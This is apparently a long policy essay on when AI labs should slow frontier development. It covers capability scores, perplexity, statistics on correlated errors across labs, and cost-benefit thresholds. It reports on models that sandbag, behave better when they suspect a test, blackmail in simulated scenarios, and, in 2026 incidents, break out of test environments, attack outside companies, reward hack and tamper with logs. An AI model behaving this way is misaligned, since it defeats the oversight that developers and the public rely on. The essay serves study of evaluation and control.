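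The delay is longer if outsiders see only released models. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own version of ECI, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, according to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the company's scale matches the public one, the gap is about five months of progress at the usual rate.

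In October 2026, Google DeepMind used its own index to argue that AI was not yet speeding up its research. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

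The finding is only partly reassuring, because if research is getting harder, an index can rise steadily while AI does a growing share of the work. If a score above the trend had been a trigger, whether it counted would have depended on Google's own explanation. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An outside evaluator would need the underlying data to tell whether the situation had changed in a few weeks or the two statements used different standards.

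### Perplexity, and the argument over it

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that a text has N tokens and that the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N to the tokens that actually came next. Then:

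loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

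Developers measure a model's loss on text it did not see in training. They do this after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and behaving as its makers want. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732 by November 2026.

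The measure has advantages as a trigger. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. A lab can also take it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives earlier warning than any test of the finished model. But nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, raises this objection in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

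Mowshowitz also points out that scores depend on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the perplexity per token is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did when comparing models with public weights. But for the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published, only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

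Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's models and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

One is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of ECI:

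| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may also be capable.

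Ivanov estimated how much this matters from 19 open-weight models that work through problems step by step. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (margin of error 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If the same holds at the frontier, a fixed limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers reliably, particularly once a limit leaves labs only the later stages to work on, but adds that halving the speed might be about the right slowdown.

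Kaplan also objects that a lab could easily make its loss look worse. It could change its training method in ways that raise the loss without weakening the finished product, which is what customers pay for. Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, but it can be as capable as any other. A lab could lower its ECI score only by selling a worse product or misreporting its results. The objection is strong against a cap that labs enforce themselves, but an evaluator inside the lab who knew how the model was trained would catch the cruder tricks.

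The last objection is that a cap on pretraining might make models less safe, because labs would put smaller models through heavier reinforcement learning, and flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores by bad means. As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same round of later training. From the smallest model to the largest, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. This support is thin, as Kaplan partly concedes, because it comes from only four models, all from one company, and the best-behaved one also showed the most awareness of being tested. There is also evidence against the objection, as OpenAI found that when loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves overseers less to read. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models will improve as well.

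These objections rule out a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan summarises it, already combined loss with "other measurements", so the two disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of how well monitors can oversee it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. On this evidence, a fall in loss justifies starting intensive tests of a model but, by itself, only weakly supports slowing every lab.

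### What a good result can hide

A low capability score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. This problem is especially serious when comparing labs. On Anthropic's version of ECI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. This difference could explain some or all of the three-point gap. A rule should therefore specify how much effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities, and require the same effort for every lab's models.

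A model may also underperform deliberately, for example if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. One check is to train it briefly on similar tasks and test it again. A large rise in its score after very little training suggests the ability was already there. If the score doesn't change, the original result is more believable, although the check could have failed to reveal the ability.

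The main problem with behavioural tests is evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's own tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic used a stricter standard, looking inside the model for signs that such awareness had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of these Anthropic figures, argues that the company reported how often this happened but hardly estimated how it changed the model's behaviour.

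The missing estimate can determine whether a trigger fires. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 43% of runs, then it misbehaves in 3.5% of the remaining runs. If it suspects one in 90% of runs, that rate is 20%. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the rate is 2% in both cases. A trigger set at 5% of the runs without suspicion would fire only when the rate is 20%, even though the overall test score is 2% in every case.

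Ordinary benchmarks also measure a model's best or average work, while safety often depends on its worst. Suppose that an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. A test of 43 runs, the number AISI gave Mythos 5, would have only a 4% chance of showing it. Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks, it would do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times. A trigger based on rare behaviour therefore needs either very large tests or records from actual use.

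### A score close to the threshold

Even an honest test of a cooperative model has a margin of error, so a rule has to cover cases where the threshold falls inside that margin. For example, Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, an ECI score of 153.99, with a margin of error from 151.54 to 158.38. If a trigger had been set at 155, the model would have scored below it. But if the errors are roughly bell-shaped on each side, there is about a one-in-three chance that the model's true ability was above the threshold.

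A rule that used the score alone would not fire. A rule designed to avoid false alarms would fire only when the whole margin of error lay above 155, at a score of about 157.5. A rule designed to avoid missed alarms would fire as soon as the top of the margin reached 155, at a score of about 150.6. That is almost seven points earlier, or nearly five months at 16.6 points a year. Amodei puts the usual gap between the leading American labs at no more than a few months, so how a rule treats error could matter more than which lab is ahead.

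A middle course is to require a smaller action when the result is uncertain. While the margin includes 155, the lab could keep the model but not use it to build more capable ones, and outside testers would have six weeks to examine it further. The rule should fix the number of further tests in advance. Suppose a model above the threshold has a one in three chance of scoring below it on any single test. If the lab could take three independent tests and report only the lowest score, that score would have a 70% chance of being below the threshold.

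More testing may not settle the matter. Four times as many independent benchmarks would roughly halve the margin, to between 152.8 and 156.2, which still includes 155. They also wouldn't correct an error that affects every test in the same direction, such as a model deliberately underperforming. The rule therefore needs a default for when the six weeks run out. Treating the threshold as crossed would give a lab that believes its model is safely below it a reason to give the testers better access, whereas letting the lab carry on would give it a reason to keep the measurement vague.

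## What does it show when several labs report the same result?

A worrying score from one lab becomes more convincing when other labs get the same result, but how much more depends on why the results agree. Labs use many of the same benchmarks, hire the same outside testers, train on much of the same internet text and copy each other's published methods. A developer may also train its model on the output of a competitor's model (distillation), which can pass on mistakes as well as abilities. Results that tend to agree because they share a cause are correlated, and four correlated results may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

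Several labs can get the same result because they share a test or because their models are alike. Suppose four labs use the same faulty scoring program, which counts a harmless action as an attack. Their agreement is then almost useless as evidence about the models, and it could be a reason to distrust a warning based on the results. But if all four models really do attack, because their makers trained them in similar ways, the danger exists at every lab, and the agreement could be a reason to apply the warning to everyone.

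### What four positive results are worth

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the newest models of all the frontier labs share a dangerous tendency, and a 95% chance that none of them does. A test comes out positive for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. In 1,000 such situations, the models would be dangerous in 50, and 40 of those would give a positive result at the first lab. The models would be safe in the other 950, but 190 of those would also give a positive result. One positive result raises the chance of danger from 5% to only 17%, or 40 out of 230.

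If the tests err independently, each positive result multiplies the odds of danger by four (the 80% true positive rate divided by the 20% false positive rate). The odds start at 1 to 19, so four positives raise them to 256 to 19, which is a 93% chance of danger.

Now add a 5% chance that the test has a flaw that makes it positive for every model, dangerous or safe. The chance of four positives becomes:

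if the models are dangerous: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8⁴ = 0.439

if the models are safe: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁴ = 0.052

Four positive results are now only 8.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, down from 256 times, and the chance of danger is about 31%. A small doubt about the test has removed most of the value of the labs' agreement as evidence. The table shows the figures for other numbers of labs.

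| Labs, all with positive results | Chance of danger if the tests err independently | Chance of danger with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 46% | 28% |
| 3 | 77% | 33% |
| 4 | 93% | 31% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 14% |

The last column falls after the third lab because a working test misses a fifth of dangerous models. If the model were dangerous, a working test would give ten positives in a row only about 11% of the time, whereas a broken test would do so every time. One negative result can therefore strengthen the case for danger. The chance of danger is 46% after three positives and a negative, higher than after four positives, because the negative rules out a flaw that makes every result positive.

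These numbers are invented, and a real flaw might affect only some models. But the example suggests that checking the test is often more useful than having another lab run it. If an inspection reduced the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to 1%, the chance of danger after four positive results would be 65% instead of 31%.

### Rules that count labs

A slowdown could start when any lab gets a positive result, or only when two labs do. Waiting for a second lab avoids most false alarms if the labs' errors are independent. Suppose four labs each use a stricter test on one model, and the test gives a false alarm for 5% of safe models and still catches 80% of dangerous ones. If all four models are safe, the chance that at least one tests positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The chance that exactly one does is 17.1%, which leaves 1.4% for two or more.

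If the results are fully correlated, all four labs always get the same answer, and either rule works like a single test:

| | Any lab | Two of four labs |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, independent results | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| False alarms, fully correlated results | 5% | 5% |
| Missed alarms, independent results | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Missed alarms, fully correlated results | 20% | 20% |

Correlation makes false alarms less common under the any-lab rule and more common under the two-lab rule. A government that chose the two-lab rule expecting one false alarm in about 70 rounds of testing could get one in 20. Correlation also makes missed alarms much more common under both rules. Real labs fall somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated, so the error rate of the test alone is not enough to work out the error rate of either rule.

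The missed-alarm figures assume that all four models are dangerous. If only one is, the second positive has to be a false alarm at another lab, and the two-lab rule would start a slowdown only about 12% of the time. That may be acceptable for a fault confined to one lab, since stopping that lab would usually be enough. The rule works poorly for a capability that the other labs will reach within a few months, because waiting for a second positive uses up the time to act after the first.

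A better rule would count separate sources of evidence instead of labs. Two positive results from the same testing company using the same software would count as one. If different evaluators got positive results using different tests, those would count as two, even if both tested the same lab's model.

### How alike the models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often different models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. Two good models will agree on many questions simply because both are right, so the paper counts only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among the 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among the 349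 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more, but accuracy mattered more. In the smaller collection, a pair's agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company, and more than 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Frontier models are among the most accurate, so coming from rival companies is weak evidence that they err independently.

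Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for chance agreement. In its simplest form:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the questions. If they actually match on 91%, they have covered half the distance from 82% to perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained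 to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it, but the researchers do not settle on a cause.

Separate tests can also agree because labs often use one model to grade another, and similar graders could make the same errors. In an experiment with nine grading models and 39 models under test, Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

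Choosing a grader from another company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models from five families to judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

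shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. For two models that each err 10% of the time, this difference would lower the rate at which both err from 4.2% to 3.3%, still far above the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Halving both models' error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the shared error rate to 2.0%. In the actual data, the shared error rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another way of reading the internal activity, it was slightly higher across families than within them. An evaluator would therefore often do better to choose a more accurate grader than to choose one from a different family.

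Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of votes and r is the correlation between each pair. Nine votes are equivalent to two independent votes if r is about 0.44, and at that correlation, results from four labs would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent results.

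All these studies concern wrong answers rather than dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested behaviour more relevant to a slowdown. It put 16 models from several developers in charge of tasks at simulated companies, then created a conflict, such as a plan to replace the model. Models from every developer resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail in at least some cases, which suggests that the tendency wasn't peculiar to one lab's training. But one team wrote all the scenarios and deliberately left the models few harmless ways to reach their goals, so the test's design may also partly explain the agreement.

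Even with multiple-choice questions, it can be hard to tell a fault in the models from a fault in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in a study got wrong. If the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer. Often far more did, and on some questions all 37 chose the same one. Such agreement could mean that the models had learned the same mistake, or that they were right and the official answer was wrong.

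### Finding out why the labs agree

Investigators can separate the two explanations by testing the same models in a different way. They can write a new test for the same tendency, bring in an evaluator who had no part in the original test, or rebuild the test environment with different software and instructions. If the positive results disappear, the original test probably produced them, but if they persist through all these changes, the models probably share the tendency. Testers can also run the original test on a model they know to be harmless, since a positive result would show directly that the test is flawed.

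The earlier example shows how much a second test can add. Four positives with a 5% chance of a shared flaw gave a 31% chance of danger. If four more labs ran the same test and also got positives, the chance would fall to 18%, because eight positives are stronger evidence that the test is flawed. If the original four labs instead ran a different test, with its own 5% chance of a flaw, and all got positives again, the chance would rise to 79%. The 79% figure assumes that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, which might not be true if they use the same grading model.

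If the fault is in the models, the next step is to find where it came from. The Decoder lists what METR thinks independent investigators need for this:

- permission to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- a way to search the training data for similar behaviour

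For a more thorough investigation, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Labs are unlikely to give a competitor this kind of access, so an outsider who works with several labs is best placed to discover that their results have the same cause.

If investigators trace the tendency to a training method that all four labs use, the later positive results add little evidence that the tendency exists, because one careful study had already established it and the other positives were to be expected. But the later results do show how far the tendency has spread, so they can still be strong evidence for slowing all the labs rather than just one.

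Identifying a shared cause also makes it easier to set a condition for resuming development, because each lab can show that it has changed the method and that the tendency is gone. A lab can show only that its model passed the latest test if the cause is unknown.

### When every lab reports that its model is safe

Shared errors can also make every lab miss the same danger. The original test gives a clean result to one dangerous model in five. Four independent clean results would cut the chance of danger from 5% to about 0.02%. If there is a 5% chance of a blind spot that hides the danger from every lab's test, the chance of danger after four clean results is 0.6%, about 30 times higher. With a 50% chance of a blind spot, the chance of danger is 3.6%, not far below the original 5%.

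A high chance of a blind spot is plausible when models often recognise that they may be being tested. Westover worries that risk assessments could give no strong sign of danger even though the risk is high, while labs are under pressure to accept the reassuring answer. A two-lab rule would make this worse, because it would require two labs to detect a danger that none of them can detect.

Anthropic's checks before release did not show that Claude Mythos 5 could behave as badly as it later did on the real internet. Anthropic attributes this to never having given its models a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Any other lab without such an exercise could have missed the same behaviour, however carefully it ran the tests it had.

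Anthropic later tried its new monitors on records of the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. Relying on that reasoning, the monitor repeated the model's mistake of treating its surroundings as simulated, so it failed to provide an independent check.

Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models to judge a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses the error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.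 An evaluator could use the same check on monitors by asking them separately whether a system in a transcript is real and whether it is simulated.

A more direct check is to train a model to misbehave in a particular way and submit it to each lab's evaluators without telling them about the flaw. If every lab's evaluators judge it safe, their clean reports on other models are weak evidence that those models don't misbehave in the same way. The check covers only dangers that testers can think of and reproduce, so it can reveal some blind spots but can't rule out others.

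### The outside systems that models entered in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests of hacking ability. A simple count gives four labs with the same result, which would satisfy any rule that requires two labs.

The OpenAI incident was the most serious. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off. Agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and attacked OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Much of the activity came from the research model.

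The agents were trying to get a good score without solving the exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In a summary, Greenblatt writes that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find the answers there. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on a message board in late May, but the company missed this and other chances to catch the problem.

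The 1,200 agents count as a single case for estimating how a typical frontier model behaves, because they ran on two models in one company's test environment and influenced each other through the message board. Their number does make the incident more dangerous.

Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. In the first three incidents it found, it had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. The fourth incident also occurred in one of Irregular's tests.

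Irregular was involved at two more labs. According to CTV News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving its model internet access, and said the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances". In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and also questions Meta's own containment and monitoring, so Irregular's error may not be the whole explanation. Willison (2026) notes that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran.

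The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google therefore count as much less than three independent pieces of evidence about why models could reach the internet. Willison also links Irregular to similar incidents at OpenAI, but according to OpenAI's report, the Hugging Face attack occurred in the company's own internal environment. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta from the OpenAI case, in which an agent found its own way out. If open connections were the whole problem, labs could fix it by checking their suppliers' work, without slowing development.

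The timing of the disclosures also makes the cases look more like a sudden wave than they were. Anthropic's fourth incident dates from January, Google's from May and OpenAI's from July, but they became public within about ten weeks, largely because one disclosure prompted others to look. The number of disclosures also does not show how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those it had reviewed. Comparing labs would require a similar figure from each.

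### Did the models share a fault?

An open connection explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why it would keep attacking once it had good reason to think the company was real. Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents changed over time. In July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model in a test). By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

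Anthropic based the new diagnosis partly on experiments in which it restarted a model partway through the original transcript and changed the evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued in most of the repeats.

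The Irregular cases all involved the same evaluator, and AISI's tests add a second. Anthropic notes that AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, so no supplier's mistake was involved. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both still took unsanctioned action, so each has misbehaved in tests by two different organisations.

The problems at OpenAI and Anthropic also show signs of a shared cause. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Its technical report discusses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its makers did not intend, and warns that persistence can make misalignment worse. Anthropic describes recklessness in similar terms. If training rewards models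 for finishing difficult tasks and rarely penalises how they do it, models from several labs could develop the same habit independently. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The evidence for this explanation is still incomplete. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that its training directly rewarded such reasoning. The incidents also differed in important ways. OpenAI's agents worked together and tried to tamper with logs, whereas Anthropic found no coordination or concealment in its four cases.

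Differences between models from the same lab also matter. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If this improvement isn't just a better ability to recognise a simulation, a lab can greatly reduce the tendency without abandoning its general approach to training. It would then be wrong to assume that every frontier model is as dangerous as the worst one.

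The case is weaker for Meta and Google. A hacking exercise instructs a model to attack, so a model that attacks whatever it can reach may only be following instructions in a badly designed test. If their models had signs that the targets were real and continued anyway, Amodei would have a much stronger basis for asking every lab to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

An evaluator who wasn't involved in the original tests could settle much of this by running all four labs' models in the same new environment. The prompts would specify exactly which systems the model may attack in half the runs and leave this unclear in the other half, as Anthropic's prompts did. If clear instructions kept all the models from attacking other systems, the main remedy would be better test design. If several labs' models still went beyond their instructions, the labs would share a problem that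 no supplier could fix for them. If only one lab's models did so, the evidence would support slowing only that lab.

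## What would a false alarm cost, and how sure should one be before acting?

Waiting for proof of danger would usually make labs act too late, but they would rarely be working if they stopped at every suspicion. How much evidence to require depends on the probability that the danger is real (p), the loss if it is real and nobody slows down (L), the share of that loss a slowdown would avert (s), and the cost of the slowdown (C).

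If nobody slows down, the expected loss is p × L. A slowdown costs C whether or not the danger is real, and leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − s) × L. Slowing down is therefore better when C + p(1 − s)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

p × s × L > C, or p > C / (s × L)

Suppose a slowdown causes a loss of 1 and, if the danger is real, prevents a tenth of a loss of 100. It then saves 10 if the danger is real, so it is worth starting when the probability of danger is above 10%. A single positive test in the earlier example would be enough, because it raised that probability from 5% to 17%.

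If labs slowed down ten times, each time on evidence of a 10% chance of danger, they would expect nine false alarms. If each slowdown did 1 unit of harm and averting a real danger prevented 10, the ten slowdowns together would do as much harm as the one that met a real danger would prevent. A false alarm therefore doesn't prove that the rule for slowing down was bad.

### Why a small first step needs less evidence

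Suppose the labs can begin with a step that costs only 0.1, such as a few weeks in which nobody uses a new model for research. If this step prevents a tenth of the loss, it is worth taking when the probability of danger is above 1%.

That is a generous assumption. A step with a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the effect would have the same 10% threshold as the full slowdown. Weaker evidence is enough to justify the smaller step only if the first weeks reduce risk more, relative to their cost, than later weeks do, or if the labs use those first weeks to find out whether the danger is real.

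Testing whether a model is dangerous can be worth the cost even when the test itself averts no harm. At a 5% chance of danger, the full slowdown would save 0.5 on average and cost 1, so the labs shouldn't start it. Suppose that for 0.1 they can run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. The test would be positive 23% of the time, and slowing down after each positive result would cost 0.23 on average. In 4% of cases the test would catch a real danger, for an average saving of 0.40. The test is therefore worth 0.17, more than it costs. A perfect test would be worth 0.45.

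### How the answer changes when people dispute the numbers

The threshold rises in proportion to the cost and falls in proportion to the loss and the share averted. Changing one number at a time gives very different rules:

| Change to the example | Slow down if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| None (cost 1, loss 100, a tenth averted) | 10% |
| The slowdown costs 3 | 30% |
| The loss would be 20 | 50% |
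| The loss would be 1,000 | 1% |
| The slowdown averts half the loss | 2% |
| The slowdown averts a hundredth of the loss | 100%, so it is never worth it |

Some opponents of a slowdown dispute the probability of disaster. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. (The company Mechanize sponsored the post to recruit software engineers, though Decker says his views are independent.) If he is right, a slowdown today would avert little in those three years and could help only if researchers used the time to prepare for later dangers. But his argument covers only extinction, and a trigger could also cover smaller disasters.

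A slowdown could be worthwhile even if AI posed no risk of extinction. Amodei, for example, fears an internet takeover that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage would be $500 billion, and a slowdown costing $50 billion would avert half of it, slowing down would be worthwhile if the chance of such a takeover were above 20%.

At the other extreme, someone who values all future generations could put the loss at 10,000 or more. The threshold in the example would then be 0.1% or lower, and almost any frontier model would exceed it before being tested. Someone who accepts these numbers doesn't need a trigger, because the numbers already justify slowing down. The rule still helps two people find out what they disagree about, because someone who doubts that slowdowns work won't be persuaded by more evidence of danger.

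### Delayed medicine and growth

The largest potential harm from a false alarm is delaying whatever good AI would have done. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, each month of delay would mean about 5 million more deaths.

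This is close to an upper limit. Many new treatments must go through long clinical trials, and for this reason Bostrom expects that AI systems just short of human level would not reduce death rates quickly. The delay is also shorter than the slowdown unless capabilities stop advancing. Six months at half speed delays progress by three months, and people can keep using existing models in the meantime, including for medical research.

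Economic growth gives a second estimate. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI could raise growth from 2% a year to 10%, a deliberately optimistic figure. If the faster growth started six months late, income from then on would be about 4% lower than without the delay, for as long as the fast growth lasted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, answer the medical argument on their book's website. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance of a cure. They also suggest that brain preservation offers a better chance to people who cannot wait. Their point about consent is fair, but a slowdown prompted by a false alarm would still delay any cures AI might bring.

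### Lost investment

The blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which investors lose interest. On this account, AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment, and the investment depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, labs would struggle to raise the same money again.

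As evidence, wolajacy cites the market reaction to the November 2026 crisis over Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated. The episode suggests that investors in AI are easily frightened, but also that a government will act quickly to restore their confidence. It also concerned the leadership of one company, not a slowdown with known terms.

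Labs would also keep paying for equipment. Suppose a lab has $100 billion of computing equipment that lasts five years, financed at 8% interest. In three months it would lose $5 billion in depreciation and pay $2 billion in interest. A rule could let the lab recover some of this by using the machines to serve customers or do safety research. Investors would probably react less to a stop of known length than to one with no stated end.

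The cost could even be negative in the long run. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Venkatesh Rao, 2026) argues that slow progress is smooth and smooth progress is fast. For example, investors would be better off with a slowdown if it prevented an accident that would have led to a much longer ban.

### The lead over China

A slowdown that covers only American labs, or only those in democracies, uses up part of their lead over China. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

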